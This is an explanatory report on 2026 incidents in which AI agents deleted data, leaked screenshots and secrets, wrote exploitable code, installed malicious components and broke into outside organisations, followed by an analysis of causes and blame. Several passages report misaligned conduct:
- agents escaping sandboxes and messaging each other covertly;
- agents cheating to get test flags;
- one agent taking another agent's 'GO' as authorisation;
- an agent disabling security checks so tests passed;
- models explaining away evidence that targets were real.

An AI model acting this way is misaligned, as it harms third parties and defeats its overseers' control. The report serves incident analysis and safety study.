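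More recent evidence comes mainly from developers, who publish test results in documents called system cards. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a test of how often models would use credentials or files from outside a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the new Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The Mythos 5.2 result probably also applies to Claude Fable 5.2, the version open to all users, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

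This is a big improvement in a behaviour that has destroyed real data. The PocketOS agent used a key from a file unrelated to its task, and a model that avoids such keys would have been less likely to reach the production volume. But the sandbox test would miss many other deletions. Grigorev's agent used only access that he had given it, and the agents that deleted ".env.old" never left the folder they were tidying, so a model could score 0% and still make both mistakes. If the harness matters as much as the experiments suggest, the same model might also behave differently in a customer's own setup.

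A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed among its limitations that such awareness might be more common than the company believed. A model may behave better when it thinks it is being watched, but it may also take risks with real systems if it wrongly believes it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

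Monitoring of actual use avoids some of these problems. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported flagging unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% (one in 10,000) of monitored completions, or individual model responses. But an agent may need dozens of responses for one job. If a job took 50, as many as one job in 200 could include a flagged action. The monitoring can also miss harmful actions, because an agent that empties the wrong folder may look much like one that empties the right one. Anthropic concluded that the flagged actions were attempts to finish the user's task, with no sign of a separate goal. The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club also seem to have been trying to finish the job when they deleted the data.

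## Agents that weakened security during ordinary work

An agent creates a security weakness when it leaves a system easier to attack, or information more exposed, than before it acted. Agents have done this during routine jobs such as fixing a page layout or setting up an email tool. They have put secrets or private data where unauthorized people could read them, written or changed code in ways that attackers could exploit, and installed malicious components.

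### Screenshots in public repositories

Programmers who change how a page looks usually show their colleagues before-and-after screenshots. *PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow in September 2026, describes more than 13,000 internal images that developers' coding agents had posted publicly on GitHub. Glow counted over 300 affected organisations, and *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) gives the exact number.

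The leaks started because agents work from a command line, which had no way to attach images to a proposed code change on GitHub, as people do through the website. Images kept in a private repository (a project's storage space on GitHub) also appear broken when linked from the description of a change. Many agents got around both problems by putting the images in a new public repository.

Glow reproduced the behaviour in its lab by asking Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, to change the colour of a header in a private version of the game Minesweeper and show the result. The agent reasoned that reviewers had to see images of the result and that the repository should contain only the page itself, and concluded that it had to host the images elsewhere. It didn't consider that strangers shouldn't see them, which most programmers would have taken for granted. It could have saved the images on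 the laptop and asked the developer to attach them.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository under the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots that included a utility company's billing records. The manufacturer's security team hadn't noticed the images, which were still up when Glow contacted the company. In 93% of the cases Glow found, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that checked only its official GitHub account would have missed them.

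The workaround could also spread between agents. At one software vendor, agents began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen of them had saved the method as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with summaries of features weeks or months from release.

Glow sells security products, so it gains from alarming findings, and it doesn't name the organisations. But those organisations could easily check its central claim because the images were public. The agents' share of the blame is less certain. Around a third of the organisations had developers running gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, the agent found gitshot and decided to use it, but some developers elsewhere may have chosen it themselves.

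Wang and colleagues turned the leak into a test and ran it three times with Codex running GPT-5.6-sol and three times with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the runs caused a leak, but six runs are too few to rule out a fairly common error, and neither model was the one Glow used.

CybelAngel's *How an AI Tool Pushed Client Strategy Notes to GitHub* describes a public repository that appeared on 28 March 2026 with 880 files of notes belonging to a consultant at a French technology firm. The notes mentioned dozens of CybelAngel's clients. Securing the repository took about 48 hours. The claim that an AI tool caused the leak comes from CybelAngel, which also discovered it.

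A secret can leak without anyone publishing it, because whatever an agent reads usually goes to the company running the model and may stay in saved logs. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a code review. It instead read all of the machine's environment variables, which are settings that programs share, often including passwords. It leaked passwords that were still in use. This account relies partly on the agent's own description of what it did, so the details are less certain than those of the screenshot leaks.

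### Meta's data exposure

In the Meta exposure of March 2026, an agent posted advice, and an employee who followed it exposed the data. Some accounts make it sound as if the agent exposed the data itself.

The Information has the best evidence, since it saw internal communications and an incident report. Its article begins by saying that the agent triggered the alert "by taking action without approval". The unapproved action the article describes is the forum post, but a reader could take the phrase to mean that the agent changed who had access. The OECD monitor's machine-written summary makes this misreading easier, because it says that the agent "acted without approval" and leaves out the employee who followed the advice.

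The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) has a fuller statement from Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, who repeated that the agent had only given advice and added that the employee who used it knew it came from a bot. A footer identified the post as a bot's, and the employee's own reply in the thread showed that they knew. Meta has a reason to blame an employee's judgement rather than a product it is developing, but The Decoder's summary of The Information's report also says that a second employee followed the advice before the exposure began.

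The evidence therefore suggests that a person made the change, following an agent's bad advice. That advice was meant only for the engineer who had asked for it. If the agent had needed approval to post it, the engineer would have had a chance to catch the error, though they might have missed it too.

Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It said that "no user data was mishandled" and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

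### Code that attackers can exploit

An agent trying to get a program to work can mistake a security check for the fault, because such checks are meant to block some actions. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 failures of coding tools that users had reported on GitHub. In one, the agent got past failing tests by commenting out security logic, so that the code no longer ran. More than 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration, which is probably when an agent is most likely to treat a security check as a fault.

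*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, by Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), provides the best measurement of how often such flaws reach the public. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications for which Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions, had written the first version and at least 90% of the code. They picked 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were live on the internet.

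Four AI auditors examined each application and produced 11,150 reports in total. The team merged duplicates, which left 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent traced each flaw through the code and tried to trigger it harmlessly on the live site, which left 1,287. Two researchers then checked those and kept only the flaws that both thought an attacker could exploit.

This left 1,186 flaws, and 91% of the applications had at least one. The researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws high or critical. The most common kind was broken access control, where a site fails to check whether a visitor is allowed to see or change something. It affected 64% of the applications, including a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large amount of customer information.

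Deng and colleagues also looked at how the flaws got there:

| How the flaw arose | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent designed the app for a quick demonstration | 174 | It stored login tokens with an "encryption" that anyone can reverse |
| The agent protected one part of the code but not the rest | 110 | It added a key check to new functions and left 11 older ones open |
| The agent fixed an error by weakening a check | 100 | It added a second login route with a password written in the code |
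| The agent left a security task for later and never did it | 50 | It let people log in without checking their password |
| The agent followed an unsafe instruction | 9 | It hid a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher, as the project's guide told it to |

Most of the other flaws arose because the agent, the user or both failed to recognise what the application needed to be secure.

Only the 100 flaws from bad fixes, about 8% of the total, are clearly cases of an agent weakening an existing system. In most of the other cases, the protection never existed. Both kinds of flaw expose the application's users, but telling an agent not to remove security checks would prevent only a small share of these flaws.

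The study by Deng and colleagues shows that people are putting insecure applications online without anyone catching the flaws first. The 91% figure doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people, because the study had no matching group of applications written by humans. Deng and colleagues also warn against directly comparing their rates with industry figures, which come from different methods. Many of the applications were quick projects, with half going from first to last change in about eight days, and a person working that fast might leave many flaws too.

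Other measurements are harder to interpret. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites a finding by CodeRabbit, a code-review company, that AI-generated code had 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code, but this counts issues of every kind, not only security flaws. It also cites an older study in which GitHub's Copilot wrote vulnerable code in about 40% of security-sensitive scenarios. That study chose tasks where mistakes were likely and tested a tool that only suggested code, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

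By 20 March 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech had traced 74 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to AI coding tools. These are surely a small part of the total, since a flaw gets an entry only if someone finds and reports it, and Deng and colleagues found far more in 200 applications. One entry from 2025 concerns sites built with Lovable, whose database access rules were so weak that an attacker could read users' data without logging in. The flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

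### Malicious tools and packages

Agents rely on components that other people wrote, including code packages, skills, and servers that give them new tools. An attacker who controls one of these can act with whatever access the agent has. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to build a project without knowing that one of its packages copies the programmer's login keys during the build. Zhong and colleagues point out that a person asked to approve the build command would see nothing unusual in it.

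Agents sometimes choose which software packages to install. Models occasionally invent package names, and an attacker can publish malware under one of those names and wait for an agent to install it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a research survey, notes that most defences still assume an assistant that only makes suggestions. A programmer installing a suggested package might notice a problem, but an agent can install it without that human check.

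Wang and colleagues found 21 reported incidents involving a component that was malicious or that changed after the user approved it. They rebuilt some of these incidents offline and tested each repeatedly with GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. The model ran a malicious skill's installer in 28 of 30 sessions. In another test, the user had installed a mail server that added a hidden recipient to every message, and the agent sent mail through it in all 30 sessions. These rates are weak evidence about the model's judgement, because any email sent through that server would have leaked and the agent had no obvious reason to distrust it.

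A third test copied a flaw that Check Point Research found in the code editor Cursor in 2025, which let a tool change after the user had approved it. The approval was tied to the tool's name, so it stayed valid when the attacker changed what the tool did. The agent caused harm in 27 of 30 sessions. When Wang and colleagues tied the approval to the tool's exact description instead, the agent caused no harm in any of 16 sessions.

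Across all tests with malicious components, the five models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, the highest rate for any type of incident in the study. They caused no harm in matching tests without the malicious component. The models with the best results on other types of incident were not much safer on this one.

People also install malicious components. In May 2026 an attacker got into a GitHub employee's computer through a malicious extension for a code editor and copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*. Sophos doesn't attribute the installation to an agent. Agents make this problem worse mainly by installing more components with less scrutiny.

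It is unclear how many of the components available to agents are dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* cites an audit of nearly 4,000 skills on the marketplace ClawHub that found security flaws in more than a third and critical flaws in 13.4%. These flaws may result from carelessness, so the share of skills that are malicious could be much lower.

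### Why people notice these weaknesses late

A deleted database disrupts a company's work, but a leaked screenshot leaves its systems running as before. An application with a missing password check may even seem to work better, because nobody has trouble logging in. Programmers test whether authorized users can log in much more often than they check that unauthorized users are kept out.

The weakness might also never lead to an attack. Strangers may never have opened most of the screenshots that Glow found, and the organisations may have no way to tell, so the harm is hard to measure. An owner can restore deleted files from a backup, but a company can't undo the exposure of a customer's billing records once a stranger has read them. It can replace a leaked password if it knows about the leak.

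In the reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The cases that users never noticed came from security researchers and typically involved silent theft of credentials. These figures count only harm that somebody eventually found, so the share that goes unnoticed must be higher.

Data loss is also more common than security harm in the collections of incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 170 failures with data loss and 101 with security breaches. Among 72 cases with real-world harm, Wang and colleagues counted 32 of data loss and 10 of data disclosure. Agents may destroy data more often than they expose it, but late discovery of security harm would produce the same pattern.

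### Prompt injection in demonstrations and in practice

Researchers have shown many times that hidden instructions can make an agent act against its user's interests. The Next Web reports that a review of 78 studies found that every coding agent tested was vulnerable, and that attackers who adapted their methods to the defences had success rates above 85%. Wang and colleagues catalogued 89 attacks on commercial products as demonstrations, and 76 of them used prompt injection. Those attacks disclosed data in 44 cases and made unauthorised changes in 27.

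Prompt injection is much rarer in their record of real-world harm, accounting for 2 of the 72 cases. Most of the other 70 had no attacker, and 8 involved an attacker who used another method.

Part of the gap exists because researchers look for prompt injection and companies pay them for finding it, so the number of demonstrations partly reflects how many people are searching. Vendors also fix many of these flaws before criminals can use them.

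Newer models resist known attacks better. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve published attacks on commercial products, five recent models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. In a wider set of tests with untrusted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions, but it caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of sessions with untrusted instructions and 29% of those without an attacker. These tests mostly used fixed attacks, whereas a determined attacker would keep changing the wording until something worked.

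The 2 cases are also a minimum, because some victims may never discover the theft. Even if the true number were several times higher, prompt injection would still be a small part of the known harm. A company whose agents read email from strangers should probably worry about it more than that share suggests, because attackers can easily reach those agents. A company whose agents work only on its own code is more likely to have an agent post a screenshot in the wrong place.

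## Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In 2026 several agents broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with their task, whereas the agents that leaked screenshots exposed data belonging to the companies they worked for.

In an undirected entry, an agent gets into a system without the owner's permission, and no person had chosen that system as a target. If a person did choose the target, the case is an ordered attack. Most of the cases below are close to the line between the two. Testers assessing the agents' hacking skills had told them to attack practice systems, but the agents moved on to real organisations that the testers had never mentioned.

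A victim may be unable to tell the two apart. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an "attacker" whose model the company couldn't identify, and said the company had reported the incident to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents had broken in.

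### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. In each task, an agent must break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had reduced the models' usual refusals so that it could measure their full abilities.

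The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could reach one internal service, which supplied software packages, and they found previously unknown flaws in it that let them get out of the sandboxes. They also used the service to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform.

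The agents were looking for test answers. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right flag by cheating. But they had read online that ExploitGym also checks how an agent found its flag, so they kept looking for a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

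Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. It still had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Elsewhere, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. An intruder looking for money or secrets could probably have done far more damage with the same access.

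Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical. We won't." Another noted that it shouldn't attack a real company and paused. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued, though no person had authorised it to.

Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, caught the intrusion. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages and getting onto the internet. In early July the agents' activity crashed the package service, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the messages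 were, so OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

According to OpenAI, the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI refined its monitoring during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

### Four Claude models on the open internet

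OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which ended in attacks on three real organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environment.

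In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also didn't list which systems the models were allowed to attack. The cases are hard to judge because the models were supposed to attack practice targets, and such exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing website would not prove that the target was real.

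Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. When it couldn't find the name, it came across a real company called almost the same thing as the fictional one and attacked that instead. It did this in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September Anthropic published a closer study of the most aggressive run. The model had downloaded all the users' email addresses and some chat histories, and had deleted a user's account, which the July report didn't mention.

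Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, meant for the fictional company in its exercise to install. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of these companies leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the company's live database.

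The third model was an internal research model whose practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, scanned roughly 9,000 addresses, and used basic methods to break into a real company's application. It downloaded files and left behind a program for controlling a machine remotely.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to end the exercise, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outsider's machine, gained administrator access, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's personal information.

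A working way for the model to give up would probably have prevented the fourth incident. Anthropic tested this by restarting the research model from a recorded point in its run with something changed. When the instructions included an approved way to give up, the model used it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### When the target began to look real

Opus 4.7 identified the company as real in all four runs and carried on each time. It treated the company as part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site. Anthropic later inserted questions at different points in the recorded run. The model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, the model answered every time that it didn't have permission.

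The model raised the question itself in only 1.5% of replays. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to the model's behaviour. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model contacted the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was only reading. A direct note from the operator forbidding access cut contact to zero.

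Before it published anything, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack, and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the machines' clocks gave the year as 2026, and explained away nearly every later sign that it was real. To publish the package, it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. Getting an email address at first seemed to require a phone number, so it looked for money to pay for one. When real security scanners installed the package, it wrote that they were part of the exercise. Anthropic acknowledged in July that a person would probably have realised much sooner that this was no longer just a test.

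The model was capable of reading the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so at only 1% of its steps. Stronger hints in the replays made it more likely to acknowledge that the internet might be real, but it went ahead about as often. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

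The research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a sealed copy. Hundreds of steps later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company off limits, and stopped. In July Anthropic called this the behaviour it most wanted to see and was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had shown it.

The September study makes that stop look more like luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance were the same for every further ten actions, and independent each time, the model would need about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might never have stopped.

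Reminders of the rules also became less effective within a few turns. A message limiting Mythos 5 to the systems named in its task stopped the model 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the message came three turns earlier. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two models. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a single warning at the start might have had little effect by the end.

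In September Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed, which it had based on what the models wrote. This matters for deciding whether the failures were mainly operational or came from the models themselves.

In Anthropic's simulated copy of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing about 30% of the time, which is better but still too often, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. Because they were right about that, the result is a weak guide to what they would do on the real internet.

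### A test with internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had a similar incident in late July 2026, but no agent had to escape to reach the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off to learn what a misused model could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also stresses that this access was deliberate, whereas the models in Anthropic's own incidents were connected by mistake.

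AISI ran 122 attempts, and in ten of them an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, an agent proposed malicious code to a real developer, who refused it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

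According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm. They are therefore near misses rather than undirected entries. But internet access does not give an agent permission to attack what it finds there, and the developer's caution prevented at least one attack from going further. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, the fourth day of the activity. It then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

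### Government websites

The agents in all these tests were told to hack something, but the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website on 18 June 2026 apparently was not. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that it was working on a health research task. The site was the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agent reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) adds that it got past access controls to do so.

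This case is more worrying for ordinary users than the hacking tests, because many people give agents research tasks. But OpenAI found it while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, so the agent probably wasn't working for a customer.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that compiles press reports and OpenAI's own account, reports that the agent reached four government systems. According to the post, OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and wrote to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The agency read the email the next day, told Australia's cyber-intelligence agency on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

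Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's late notice unacceptable, and a task force began investigating, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026). Investigators had to establish what data the agent had reached and whether it had affected other systems. OpenAI has conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show the Australian government was also slow.

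Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released in October, describes milder cases of Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, submitting a sensitive form, and evading the limits of its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

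The form that drew the most attention was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On the police site, it submitted a tip suggesting that it might have information about a case (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

Anyone can fill in the form used in the Philadelphia case, so submitting it does not count as entering another organisation's system without instructions. The mistake was sending a false tip. It was marked as spam and probably took up little of detectives' time, but a more convincing tip could have sent them after a false lead. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes police as saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

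### How the affected organisations found out

The Hugging Face breach was the first breach by an autonomous AI agent to become public, but other agents had already entered real systems without the owners knowing. In late July, Fortune (2026) called the Hugging Face breach "the first significant autonomous AI hack".

| Case | When the agent acted | Who identified it | When the affected party learned of it |
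|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | After Anthropic found it in August |
| The three incidents in Anthropic's July report | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 27 July for the two organisations Anthropic could reach at first |
| Australian government systems | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, in mid-August | September; OpenAI's email was dated 10 September |
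| Hugging Face | From 10 July 2026 | Hugging Face | It detected the intrusion itself, by 16 July |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | 7 October |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date for Philadelphia. The police therefore waited 81 days to learn where the tip had come from, and Australia waited 84 days for OpenAI's email.

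Hugging Face was the only victim in the table known to have detected a break-in by itself. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, even though the models had used basic methods. They learned of the break-ins because Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI found the Australian case in a review that began for the same reason. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI's own alert on 19 July might have led to the same searches. Without Hugging Face's detection or OpenAI's alert, several of these organisations might still not know.

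## Deciding what caused an incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by using flaws in a package service and credentials that users had left online. This happened after OpenAI restarted tests in which staff had already seen agents reach the internet. The break-in would probably not have happened without the flaws, or without the exposed credentials, or if the tests had not been restarted. People who argue about an incident still usually want to find one culprit, and they often confuse what caused it with who was at fault.

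A cause is anything without which the harm would not have happened, while fault lies with whoever should have prevented it. PocketOS would not have lost its database if everyone had stayed home that Friday, so going to work was a cause of the deletion, but nobody would call it a fault. Deciding who was at fault means asking what each party knew, what it had promised, and how easily it could have stopped the harm.

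### PocketOS, one layer at a time

Most incidents have several layers that someone could blame: the model, the harness, the user's instructions, the credentials, the infrastructure provider, the backups and sometimes an attacker. The table changes one layer of the PocketOS case at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Layer | What changes | Does PocketOS still lose its data? |
|---|---|---|
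| Model | It stops and asks when its key doesn't work | No |
| Harness | Cursor asks a person before it sends the deletion request | Probably not, if the person reads the request |
| User's instructions | The rules forbid all deletions, not only destructive git commands | Perhaps; the agent had already broken a rule against guessing |
| Credentials | The token can manage domains and nothing else | No, unless the agent finds another key |
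| Infrastructure provider | Railway holds API deletions for 48 hours, as its website did | Only until somebody undoes the deletion |
| Backups | PocketOS has a recent copy that it can reach | Yes, but probably for hours and not two days |
| Attacker | Nothing, because nobody has suggested that there was one | Yes |

A change to the model, the harness, the token or Railway's API alone would probably have prevented the incident, so all four were causes. "The AI did it" and "it was bad access control" are therefore both true, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

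The backups affected how much harm the deletion caused. A recent copy would not have prevented the deletion, but it might have let the rental firms recover their bookings before Saturday's customers arrived. Without the offsite copies that Railway kept, three months of records would have been permanently lost.

These answers depend on what replaces the missing layer. Crane was already using what he called the most capable model in the industry, so in April he couldn't have followed the advice to buy a better one. The agent found the token while searching for a key, and if that token had carried narrower permissions, the agent might just have looked for another.

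Anyone who wants to give an incident a single cause has to choose it by convention. When a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues record the one closest to the agent's decision. This makes sense for a study of agents, but it tends to leave out causes such as Railway's missing undo. The machine-written entry in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision", which is accurate but incomplete.

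### Who was at fault at PocketOS

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. PocketOS paid for a top model, wrote safety rules, and used a popular tool in roughly the way vendors recommend. Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that could stop an agent from destroying a production system. Crane says Cursor knew its protections could fail. He says that in December 2025, after an agent ran commands even though the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict agents.

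Railway had promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform the day before the deletion. Crane could reasonably assume that both companies had prepared for agents. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

His case is weaker on the backups. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and a company whose customers depend on its data every day should have kept a copy somewhere else. Some people also blamed him for the key. One reply to sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, said that customers should be fine if they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did".

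Railway's best defence is that its API worked as designed. Other companies' programs call the API and rely on a valid request having the same result every time. A prompt to type "DELETE" might not help much, because an agent could also type the word. Abdelwahab adds that Railway offered narrower tokens. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the culprit was a "rogue customer AI" granted a token with full permissions. "Granted" is misleading because, by Abdelwahab's own account, the agent found the token on the user's machine.

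Delaying a deletion doesn't require anyone to confirm it. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website, and it extended the delay to its API within four days of the deletion. Railway probably bears the largest share of the fault, because an earlier customer's loss had shown it the danger and it could fix the problem quickly. Tom's Hardware also read Abdelwahab's post as an admission of some culpability.

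ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and its story includes no reply from either. Cursor's maker could fairly argue that the harness had no way to recognise the production database, because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and that PocketOS had left a powerful key where the agent could read it. But that doesn't explain why the request went through without a pause, since a simple filter could have caught the word "volumeDelete" in it. Crane's post doesn't say whether PocketOS had switched off Cursor's approval prompts. If it had, PocketOS would bear more of the fault.

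Outside critics interpreted the same facts differently. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls the deletion "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". Aaron Rose of Check Point calls an agent "a new kind of identity" that needs its own account, permissions and audit trail. Both companies sell security products and stand to benefit from these diagnoses. Techzine attributes as much of the risk to the infrastructure as to the agent. Guccione's phrase names two causes, the agent's access and its autonomy, and the table supports him on both.

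### The argument that these are ordinary engineering failures

People who call these incidents ordinary failures of engineering rely on four premises:

1. An agent can do only what its credentials and the systems it reaches allow.
2. In the well-known cases, they allowed far more than the task needed.
3. A person or a simple script with the same access could have done the same damage.
4. Engineers already know the remedies, such as narrow keys, delayed deletion and separate backups.

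They conclude that the agent only exposed an existing weakness, and that companies should fix that weakness instead of worrying about AI.

The PocketOS and Replit incidents both fit the claim about excessive access. The claim about people also has good support, since the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April may well have done it by hand. But this shows only that a person could cause the same harm, not that a person would be as likely to. Few engineers with a login problem in staging would search unrelated files for another key and then delete a disk without checking what was on it.

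Agents can do only what their access allows, but a system's owners may not know what that access is. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes through flaws that nobody knew about, so their actual access was very different from what the owners thought it was.

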